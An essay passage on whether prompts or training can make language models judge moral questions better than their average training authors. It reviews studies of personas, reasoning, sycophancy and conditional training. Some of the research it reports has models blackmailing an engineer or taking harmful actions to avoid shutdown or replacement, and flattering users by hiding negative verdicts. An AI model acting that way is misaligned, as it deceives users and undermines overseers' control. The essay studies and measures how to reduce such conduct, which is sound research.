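The objection goes too far if it applies to every prompt, because people can often recognize a good argument they could not have produced. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes the related point that the factors of a huge number are much easier to check than to find. A model that accurately predicted which arguments would persuade careful readers might therefore write something wiser than those readers could. The readers' shared errors would still limit the model, since most people who heard Lay's arguments rejected them.

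### Asking for something rare or unreal

Hubinger and colleagues treat a prompt as evidence about the world. On their account, a good predictive model infers what situation would have produced the prompt, then predicts what would come next in that situation. Adding "written by the wisest person alive" to a prompt doesn't make it true, so the model may still infer that someone else wrote the text.

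Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", meaning the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The model wrote that "there is no single solution", much as a typical article would. When they labeled the same heading as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. They point out that this gave them an article presented as a solution, but didn't show whether it was the model's best attempt. Likewise, a prompt for the wisest moral treatise ever written may produce a treatise that is only presented as wise.

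The more unlikely the author described in a prompt, the more likely it is that the text came from some other source. It could be fiction, a parody, or a prompt that somebody wrote to get a good answer out of a model. An AI could also have written it. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from two great human players, but by 2022 it would have come from computers. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a request for superhuman work could lead a powerful model to predict the output of a malign AI that tries to manipulate its readers. For moral advice today, a milder version of the problem seems more likely. Chatbots now write a lot of calm, balanced advice, so a model asked to write as a wise adviser may partly imitate a chatbot.

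One suggested way to make a description more believable is to add observations, such as detailed reviews and signed endorsements from experts. This could work for a technical problem, but for a moral blind spot, the endorsements would come from people who share it.

Someone might instead ask a model what moral philosophers will write in 2150. The paper's informal tests suggest that the models of the time handled such requests poorly. GPT-3.5 tended to write from the standpoint of a person living now, even when told otherwise. An earlier model often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, though it accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. These models are old and the tests were small. But if current models behave the same way, they will answer questions about what our descendants will condemn by drawing mostly on present-day writing about the future.

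### Expert personas

On factual questions, asking a model to answer as an expert can make its answers worse. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested 12 personas on six models in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a brief expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. One model, asked for the probability that two dice add up to at least 3, correctly answered 35/36 without a persona. When asked to answer as a mathematician, it counted nine outcomes below 3, although there is only one.

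The personas did help with tasks where tone and format matter, such as drafting a professional email. A "safety monitor" persona also raised the refusal rate for one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. In models trained to reason at length, an expert persona matched to the task did no better than a random one, so the benefit came from the extra text rather than the expertise. Most of the models were small, and the losses may not carry over to current ones. The results are still a reason for caution about moral advice, because readers reward tone there too, and a wise persona could win their approval without improving the model's judgment.

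Personas change moral answers. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models answer a 30-question moral survey as each of 100 characters, using ratings from 0 to 5. For each question, they calculated how much the average rating varied between characters. The typical standard deviation was between 0.66 and 1.04 points, depending on the model.

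Some models were also much steadier than others when they answered repeatedly as the same character. The spread was about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 for DeepSeek V3. Steadiness had almost no correlation with how far the characters moved a model's ratings, so a model can be very consistent within each role and still give different moral ratings in different roles. Costa and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to personas comes mainly from pretraining, since it differs little between companies. That would also fit the author mixture, but the study tested no base models. The survey also has no right answers, so it can't show whether any character judged better than the default.

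Naming a value in the prompt may not have the expected effect either. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models told to prioritize avoiding harm donated 39% less than models told to prioritize loyalty.

No published study appears to have tested Sutskever's prompt on moral questions that most people may get wrong. The nearest evidence comes from TruthfulQA, where a prompt that introduced a careful Professor Smith mostly led GPT-3 to decline to answer.

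### Asking for reasoning first

Another approach is to ask a model to reason before it gives a verdict. Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, compared several prompts on 12 open models and four collections of moral questions. The table shows the average gain over asking for a verdict alone:

| Prompt | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
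| Give reasons, then a verdict | 3.6 |
| Reason from a list of basic human values and from care ethics | 3.7 |
| Reason from first principles | 7.3 |

Care ethics emphasizes empathy and duties within relationships. The researchers chose the last two prompts because they had done best in a trial with two of the models on the same four collections, so the gains from those prompts may be somewhat inflated.

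"Accuracy" here means agreement with the labels in each collection, so these gains are good evidence that reasoning helps a model reach the answer the labelers expected. But if the labelers all made the same mistake, a model that avoided it would score lower. A prompt can therefore raise the score by bringing a model closer to typical judgment.

Reasoning seems to change fewer verdicts in newer models. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 scenarios with their built-in reasoning turned off (or, for Gemini, set to a minimum) and then turned on at a modest setting. The models also had to say which ethical theory their answer relied on, such as utilitarianism:

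| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed | Stated theory changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Every model changed its stated theory more often than its verdict, as we might expect if reasoning often produces a new justification for the same answer. But Claude and GPT-5.5 wrote so little that this hardly tests careful thought.

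On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with reasoning. Madur selected those scenarios because the models disagreed on them, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat even if the models had answered again without reasoning. Agreement over all 100 scenarios barely changed, which suggests that reasoning also created some new disagreements. Higher agreement also doesn't show that the models' judgments improved, because they may share the same error.

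Reasoning may help a model act on its existing moral judgment more than it improves that judgment. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes two open models, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3, that sometimes chose actions they judged wrong. The researchers had each model think about what was at stake before it acted, and compared its choices with those it made after an unrelated task of the same length. For Llama 3.1, thinking about the stakes cut the tendency to choose the wrong action to about 30% of its level after the unrelated task. For OLMo 3, the figure was about 72%, although a length limit nearly always cut its reasoning short. This effect is useful if a model has good judgment, but a model that shares its society's blind spot would act on that more reliably too.

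Hubinger and colleagues point out that a predictive model's reasoning is only as trustworthy as the reasoner it predicts. For example, many ministers in 1738 could argue at length that Scripture allowed slavery.

### Telling a model to avoid bias

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model would behave better when simply told to, using Anthropic's chat models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. In one question, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the model must say who was not comfortable using the phone. The story doesn't include this information, so the right answer is that it can't be determined, but a model that relies on stereotypes picks the grandfather.

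Without instructions to avoid bias, larger models were more biased. The largest model's bias score fell by 84% when the prompt asked for an unbiased answer that does not rely on stereotypes and the model first wrote about how to give one. The effect appeared in models with at least 22 billion parameters.

The researchers never defined bias, so the models had to rely on the concept they had learned from text. I think this is the best evidence that a prompt can improve a moral answer by naming only a general ideal, but it has two weaknesses. The right answer to every question of this kind was "can't be determined", so a model could do well just by becoming more reluctant to choose. The prompt also named a wrong that people had already identified and written about at length. An instruction to avoid prejudice would have meant something much narrower to most white writers of the 1840s.

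In the other experiments, the instruction did not reliably lead to impartial answers. In one, the largest model decided whether to admit law school students to a class, and the students differed only in race. By default, it favored white students by 3%. After being told not to consider race and reasoning about how to comply, it favored Black students by 7%. Ganguli and colleagues note that some people might want this as a remedy for past injustice, but the instruction was to ignore race. In a test about pronouns and occupations, they could change the instruction to remove the link between gender and job almost entirely or to make it match employment statistics, so the user had to judge which result was fair.

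Later papers disagree about how capable models are of moral self-correction. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) challenges the 22-billion-parameter threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) examines models' behavior and internal activity, and concludes that the models are neither morally sensitive nor able to make good use of outside feedback. These results may be compatible, since a model could learn which answers people expect when they ask it to avoid stereotypes, but still be unable to tell a biased answer from a fair one.

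### Hearing the other side

A prompt can also ask a model to consider everyone affected, or to imagine that the facts were different. In the trial by Chakraborty and colleagues, asking how each action would affect each person worked about as well as asking for step-by-step reasoning. Counterfactual prompts gave less consistent results. First-principles prompts did better than either, but again this was measured by how well the answers agreed with the labels.

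Unlike these prompts, role reversal can expose a mistake without an answer key. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a test that gives a model the same conflict from both sides. In one example, someone is angry at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. The model judges the child's version and then the mother's. If it sides with whoever is asking each time, its judgments are inconsistent.

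*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) extends the idea to outside influence by posing each moral choice with no push, with a push toward one option, and with a matching push toward the other. A model's preference without a push explained only a limited share of its response to the pushes. Asking a question once, in neutral words, therefore reveals little about how firmly a model holds its answer.

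In Madur's study, reasoning made some models more consistent when details such as a person's race, religion or occupation changed. Ten of the situations came in three versions that differed only in such details. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's verdict varied between versions in three of the ten situations and GPT-5.5's in two. With reasoning, each model's verdict varied in one. No model became less consistent. Ten situations are too few for firm conclusions, but changing a verdict because of these details is usually a mistake, so the improvement is easier to interpret than greater agreement between models.

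### One question, three prompts

The following example is an illustration, and the answers are invented. Suppose a grocery chain's buyer asks:

> We buy pork from farms that keep pregnant sows in crates too narrow to turn around in. Is it wrong to keep buying it?

The author mixture for this question consists mostly of people who write about buying pork from such farms, including trade journalists, company spokespeople and animal welfare campaigners. A base model might answer as any of them. An assistant would probably say that the crates raise welfare concerns and that many companies are phasing them out.

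The buyer could add a persona:

> Answer as a person of great insight and wisdom would, even if no such person has ever lived.

This prompt gives less weight to the trade press and more to people who write in the voice of a sage. The model might reply that a wise buyer would weigh the animals' suffering against the farmers' livelihoods and move forward with patience and compassion. That answer would fit almost any dispute, however thoughtful it sounds. With "slaves" and "planters" in place of "animals" and "farmers", it could have appeared in a moderate newspaper in 1845. A reader can use this kind of substitution to check whether an answer contains an insight about the case or only matches the popular image of wisdom.

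The buyer could instead ask for a consistency check:

> Before you answer, describe three cases where someone does much the same thing to a different kind of being. Judge each one. If your verdicts differ, name the difference between the cases that explains why, and say whether you would accept that difference as a reason in other cases. Then answer my question.

Here the model's own words change the mixture most. Suppose it describes a person who keeps a pregnant dog in a crate where she can't turn around. Its text now resembles pages about cruelty to dogs, whose writers nearly all condemn such cruelty. The model then has to explain why a sow is different. The prompt also gives more weight to people who argue by comparing cases, such as judges and philosophers, whichever side they take.

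The check can still fail. The model might choose only easy comparisons, such as hens in cages. It might repeat the common view that dogs are companions and pigs are food, or decide that crating the dog is fine too. But the buyer can then see the reason and judge it. The prompt doesn't mention dogs or hint at a verdict, so if the model concluded that buying the pork was wrong, the prompt's writer would not have chosen that conclusion for it.

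The model also has to come up with a relevant comparison, and better prompts may not help much with that. Skórski and Landowska (*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, 2025) had models label the moral concerns in tweets and Reddit comments. Better prompts raised the models' scores by at most 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is only indirect evidence, because labeling a tweet is quite different from finding an analogy.

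### When a model adapts to the user

The buyer could also have begun with "I've raised hogs for thirty years" or "I volunteer at an animal shelter". Neither fact affects whether the crates are wrong, but either could change the model's answer. People mostly write for readers who share their views, so a text that opens with a hog farmer's question will probably continue with an answer that suits hog farmers. Yu and colleagues cite work by Simmons on this "moral mimicry", in which a model fits its moral justifications to the inferred identity of the person asking.

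Post-training can make this worse. *ELEPHANT* (2025) introduced a test of how much models protect a user's self-image, and found that they do so far more often than people do. It also found that the human preference datasets used in post-training implicitly reward such answers.

A model may give a user a kinder verdict than it would otherwise reach. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models judged people's accounts of their own conduct, once as an independent evaluator and once in a reply to the person. Models that had judged the person to be in the wrong often left that out of the reply. A user may therefore get a more honest answer by asking as an outsider than as the person involved.

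Wording can have a similar effect, since opposing camps often use different names for the same thing, such as "estate tax" and "death tax". *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that swapping contested terms reversed which side a model took in 16.9% of comparisons for open models and 4.2% for three closed ones. When users described themselves, their stated ideology changed the answers much more than their race, gender, age or education.

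Some sensitivity to context is reasonable, and people's moral judgments also shift with circumstances. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 22 models and found that nearly all of them shifted their judgments with context. But it also found that a model can match people's judgments of the basic scenarios and still respond differently from people when the context changes.

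Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, measured how far an opposing argument moves a model. Eight models rated 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then read an argument for a different position. The models moved 30% to 50% of the way toward that position when it was one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% when it was at least four points away. Factual questions did not show the same pattern in the four models tested, and one of them, Qwen-3.7-Max, did not move toward the wrong answers at all. So a model that keeps its factual answers when challenged may still change its moral ratings, most readily when the user disagrees only slightly. An argument like Lay's, far from what everyone else believed, would have had much less effect.

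Models were also more easily swayed by a position when the researchers presented it as the model's own earlier answer. This is a problem for the consistency check, because a careless verdict on the first case could influence the verdicts that follow. The buyer could avoid this by asking about each case in a separate conversation and comparing the answers.

In another experiment, Wang and Koch had a model discuss each dilemma with three copies of itself, which argued for assigned positions. The more capable models kept their positions against a majority but gave in when all three copies opposed them. One became more confident in its position when a single copy agreed with it. A user who wants a debate about a possible blind spot would therefore do better to assign a speaker to dissent. If only 1% of authors hold the dissenting view, three speakers drawn at random from the author mixture would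 include a dissenter about 3% of the time. The user doesn't need to know which side is right to assign the role, only to suspect that the agreement might be a mistake.

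## Can training be arranged to favor a model's best sources?

A prompt can pick out better authors only if their writing carries a distinguishing sign. A developer can add such a sign during training. This method, called conditional training, keeps next-token prediction and changes only the text the model predicts from.

### How a label changes the prediction

First, a person or a program scores every passage in the training text. The developer turns each score into a label, such as "high" or "low", and puts it in front of the passage. The network then trains in the usual way, except that it can also see the label:

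loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(true next token | label, all the text before it)

After training, the developer puts the label "high" in front of each question.

Of the 100 authors who finish the sentence "Slavery is", 45 write "right", 15 "tolerable" and 40 "wrong". Suppose a modern reader labels 20 of their passages "high" and the other 80 "low", and that 15 of the "high" passages use "wrong", three use "right" and two use "tolerable". An accurate model then writes "wrong" 75% of the time after the label "high" and 31% of the time after "low". The average loss on that word falls from 1.01 to 0.94 because the label helps predict which word the author will use.

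The limit that Zhang and colleagues proved still applies to each label separately. If the prompt includes the label "high", a randomly sampled answer is as good, on average, as the training passages with that label. A stricter labeler can raise that average but leaves fewer "high" passages for the model to learn from. A label above any used in training would require the model to extrapolate, as Sutskever's prompt does.

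With labels, a model can learn from low-scoring passages without imitating them. Deleting those passages would also raise the average, but a model that had never read a defense of slavery would be poorly prepared to answer one.

### Insults, private data and untidy code

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested this on models the size of the smallest GPT-2, each trained from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. They wanted one model to avoid offensive text, another to avoid personal information such as email addresses, and a third to write Python code that follows the language's style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code, and the researchers used the scores to mark each one good or bad.

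For offensive text, a classifier estimated the probability that each output was toxic. The average was 0.0141 for an ordinary model and 0.0011 for a model prompted with the good label. Using labels from the start of training also helped: on personal information, the model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013, and one that received them only in the second half scored 0.0018 (lower is better). The labels only slightly reduced scores on language benchmarks, though the labeled code model did worse on programming tests. Filtering out the bad text also worked well, but it damaged general ability on two of the three tasks. None of the methods made the models safe against hostile prompts, which kept drawing out worse text over ten rounds.

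These experiments used tiny models and are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed that labels can move a model well away from the average of its training text. However, the labels were for things like code style, which a program can check, and toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful comments that might drive people out of a discussion. A courteous sermon defending slavery could therefore get the good label, while one of Benjamin Lay's denunciations of slavery might well get the bad one.

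### Labeling text by source or quality

A label can name a document's source instead of scoring it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain in front of its text for the first 90% of training, then left the domains out so that the model would also work without them. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched the average benchmark performance of an ordinary one trained on 50% more text.

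Users could also exert some control over the model's output by putting a domain before the prompt. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7% with no domain, 60.9% with the domain of a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's domain made toxic output less likely. Domains scrambled into meaningless codes worked equally well, which suggests that domains help mainly by showing the model which documents belong together.

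With this method, nobody has to rank the sources for training, but the user has to judge them when using the model. A model trained on labeled newspapers from the 1840s could answer as *The Liberator*, William Lloyd Garrison's abolitionist paper, or as the Charleston *Mercury*, which defended slavery, and the user would have to know which one to ask for.

Quality labels rank the text, and whether they help seems to depend on how finely they divide it. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but that quality scores made no noticeable difference. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) compared a three-level score with one at least ten times finer. The coarse score again didn't help, but a model trained with the fine one needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Both scores were estimates of educational value,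 made by a program trained on a language model's ratings.

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, came closest to asking a model for its best sources. A language model rated documents for writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency, and combined the ratings into one of five labels from "low" to "high". A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with labels on its math and code documents averaged 48.7 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for ordinary training. On grade-school math problems, the score rose from 35.8 to 50.2. The improvement depended on using a label to ask for high quality, because an existing model given further training with labels did only about as well as an ordinary one when tested without a label.

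They also tried replacing the label with a one- or two-sentence critique, which worked even better. A critique could also point out a moral flaw, such as a passage ignoring the people a practice harms. But none of the five ratings concerned morality, and no published study appears to have trained a model on labels for the quality of moral reasoning.

Labels can also do harm. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels became worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt. A plain moral question is a short prompt, so a model trained this way might depend heavily on the label.

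### Adding text that describes better behavior

Developers can also write new training text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added synthetic news articles, stories and research papers in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and act well. They then asked 6.9-billion-parameter models what they would do as an AI assistant in similar situations. In one, an AI designing its successor must decide whether to give the successor the developers' goals or its own. Even on questions with no matching documents, misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most existing text about AI helped much less than adding good examples.

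The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text, but presumably a much larger share of the text about AIs facing such choices. Their weight in the author mixture depends on this second share. The phrase "AI assistant" acts as a label, and the developers wrote much of the text that follows it.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* makes the label explicit. A language model read documents from the training text and wrote short first-person reflections on them, guided by a written list of values. The researchers inserted these reflections into about 10% of the documents, each after a marker for the assistant. The resulting three-billion-parameter models ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, whereas the other models favored learning and creativity. To check where the values came from, the researchers removed every post-training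 example that cited a particular principle. The models still cited such principles 21% as often as they otherwise would have, so they had carried the principles over from pretraining.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to instill a value that ordinary training mostly neglects. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic reports in which respected institutions treat animal welfare as a normal part of good decisions. The model's answers to 26 questions about animals improved far more than those of a model trained on chat examples. But the reports gave the model about 27 times as many tokens to learn from as the chat examples did. Also, a language model graded the answers, and nobody had checked its grades against those of human experts.

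Anthropic has used similar methods on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. They tested whether the models would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) combined documents explaining a set of principles with example conversations, and tested whether models would take harmful actions to avoid being replaced.

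| Experiment | Added text | Measured change | Did it last? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tice and colleagues | 5.5 billion tokens | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% | Yes: 9% after post-training, against 34% without the added text |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | 2.7 billion tokens | Risky choices were 18 points less common after post-training | Partly: training on chemistry weakened it, but a lead remained |
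| Kutasov and colleagues | Constitution documents and stories | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% | Yes: in a related test, the benefit survived reinforcement learning |
| Li and colleagues | 41 million tokens in one test | Harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and 54% to 7% in another | The figures already include training on conversations |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | About 3,000 documents | Animal-welfare score of 77%, against 40% with chat examples | No: 52.2% against 51.7% after 5,000 ordinary examples |

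The concern for animals may have faded because the model was trained on too little text, since Tice's team used about a thousand times as much. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest another reason, that they started from a model that had already been through post-training. The kind of later training also matters. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, a model with similar training scored 60.2% on a later version of the animal test. Training on general helpfulness lowered the score to 35.7%. When the model was trained on code instead, it scored 65.2%, and the difference from 60.2% could be chance.

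The experiments gave different results on timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents near the end of pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reflections added only at the end did not improve choices in the moral dilemmas. The two teams used different texts and tests, so both results could be right.

For moral judgment, the most interesting result may be that training on ethical reasoning worked better than training on good behavior alone. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do something unethical in situations much like the test. This reduced misaligned behavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI gave thoughtful advice to people facing their own dilemmas, worked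 just as well.

All this is good evidence that a model does not have to take its values from the bulk of its training text. But it is not evidence that a model can judge better than its developers, because Anthropic's researchers already knew that blackmail was wrong and measured how often the model's output matched that judgment.

### Who decides which passages are best?

Now suppose a proslavery minister of 1845 labels the 100 passages. He also labels 20 as "high", of which 18 contain "right", one contains "tolerable" and one contains "wrong". After his "high" label, the model's output condemns slavery 5% of the time, compared with 40% without labels. The average loss falls to 0.90, lower than with the modern reader's labels, because the minister's choices were more consistent. A label lowers the loss to the extent that it helps predict the text, even if it reflects the labeler's prejudice.

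So conditional training removes the limit set by the average author, but replaces it with one set by whoever writes the labels. Added training text is likewise limited by whoever writes it. Li and colleagues first trained two copies of a model on different explanations of the same cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other's to a love of America. After both copies were trained on identical statements of the preferences, the first also preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The documents about animals also promoted compassion without arguing for it, by associating it with prestigious institutions and good results. Appeals to authority worked especially well. Someone could presumably promote a much worse value in the same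 way.

Having a language model do the scoring doesn't solve this, because its standards come from its own training. Kutasov and colleagues found that selecting examples with the model that scored Claude's answers during post-training worked worse than having another language model check whether the AI had behaved well. They think the scoring model, like Claude, had a poor sense of good behavior in these situations.

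A defender of labeling can reply that labelers can often recognize a better argument than they could have written. Suppose 10% of passages contain such an argument, and a labeler labels 80% of those passages "high", along with 10% of the rest. Then 47% of the passages labeled "high" contain a better argument. If two independent labelers must both choose "high", the figure is 88%. A model trained on these labels could reason better than either labeler.

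The reply works only if labelers approve good passages more often than bad ones, and in a blind spot they do the opposite. If they approve only 10% of passages containing the better arguments against an accepted practice and 30% of all other passages, fewer than 4% of the passages labeled "high" contain a better argument. Requiring approval from a second labeler from the same society lowers that share to about 1%.

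Labelers might do better on cases where their own society has nothing to lose. Many white Virginians who would have marked down an attack on slavery at home could recognize a strong argument for freeing American sailors enslaved in Algiers. A developer could collect labels only on passages about Algiers, then ask the model for a "high" answer about Virginia. But from those labels the model could learn that nobody may own another person, or only that nobody may own an American. The cheese experiment suggests that a written explanation can determine which lesson a model learns, and the labelers might provide the right explanation themselves. A Virginian explaining why the sailors should go free might well appeal to a natural right to liberty, even if he didn't intend to apply it to the people enslaved on his own farm.

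A model trained on such explanations might then do what the reformers at Seneca Falls did, and apply a principle more widely than its author intended. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, models extended written values to dilemmas the training hadn't covered, but that was the intended result. None of these experiments tested whether a model would follow a principle to a conclusion that the principle's author rejected.

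Anthropic says it wants something like this. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the company hopes that if Claude comes to see further than humans do on ethical questions, it will use honest argument to help people see further too. That hope is not evidence that any Claude model has done this or that the training can produce one that does. Some of the training could work against that goal. When Kutasov and colleagues prepared their examples of ethical advice, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. If a first draft contained a moral insight that the constitution's writers lacked, that step might have removed it.
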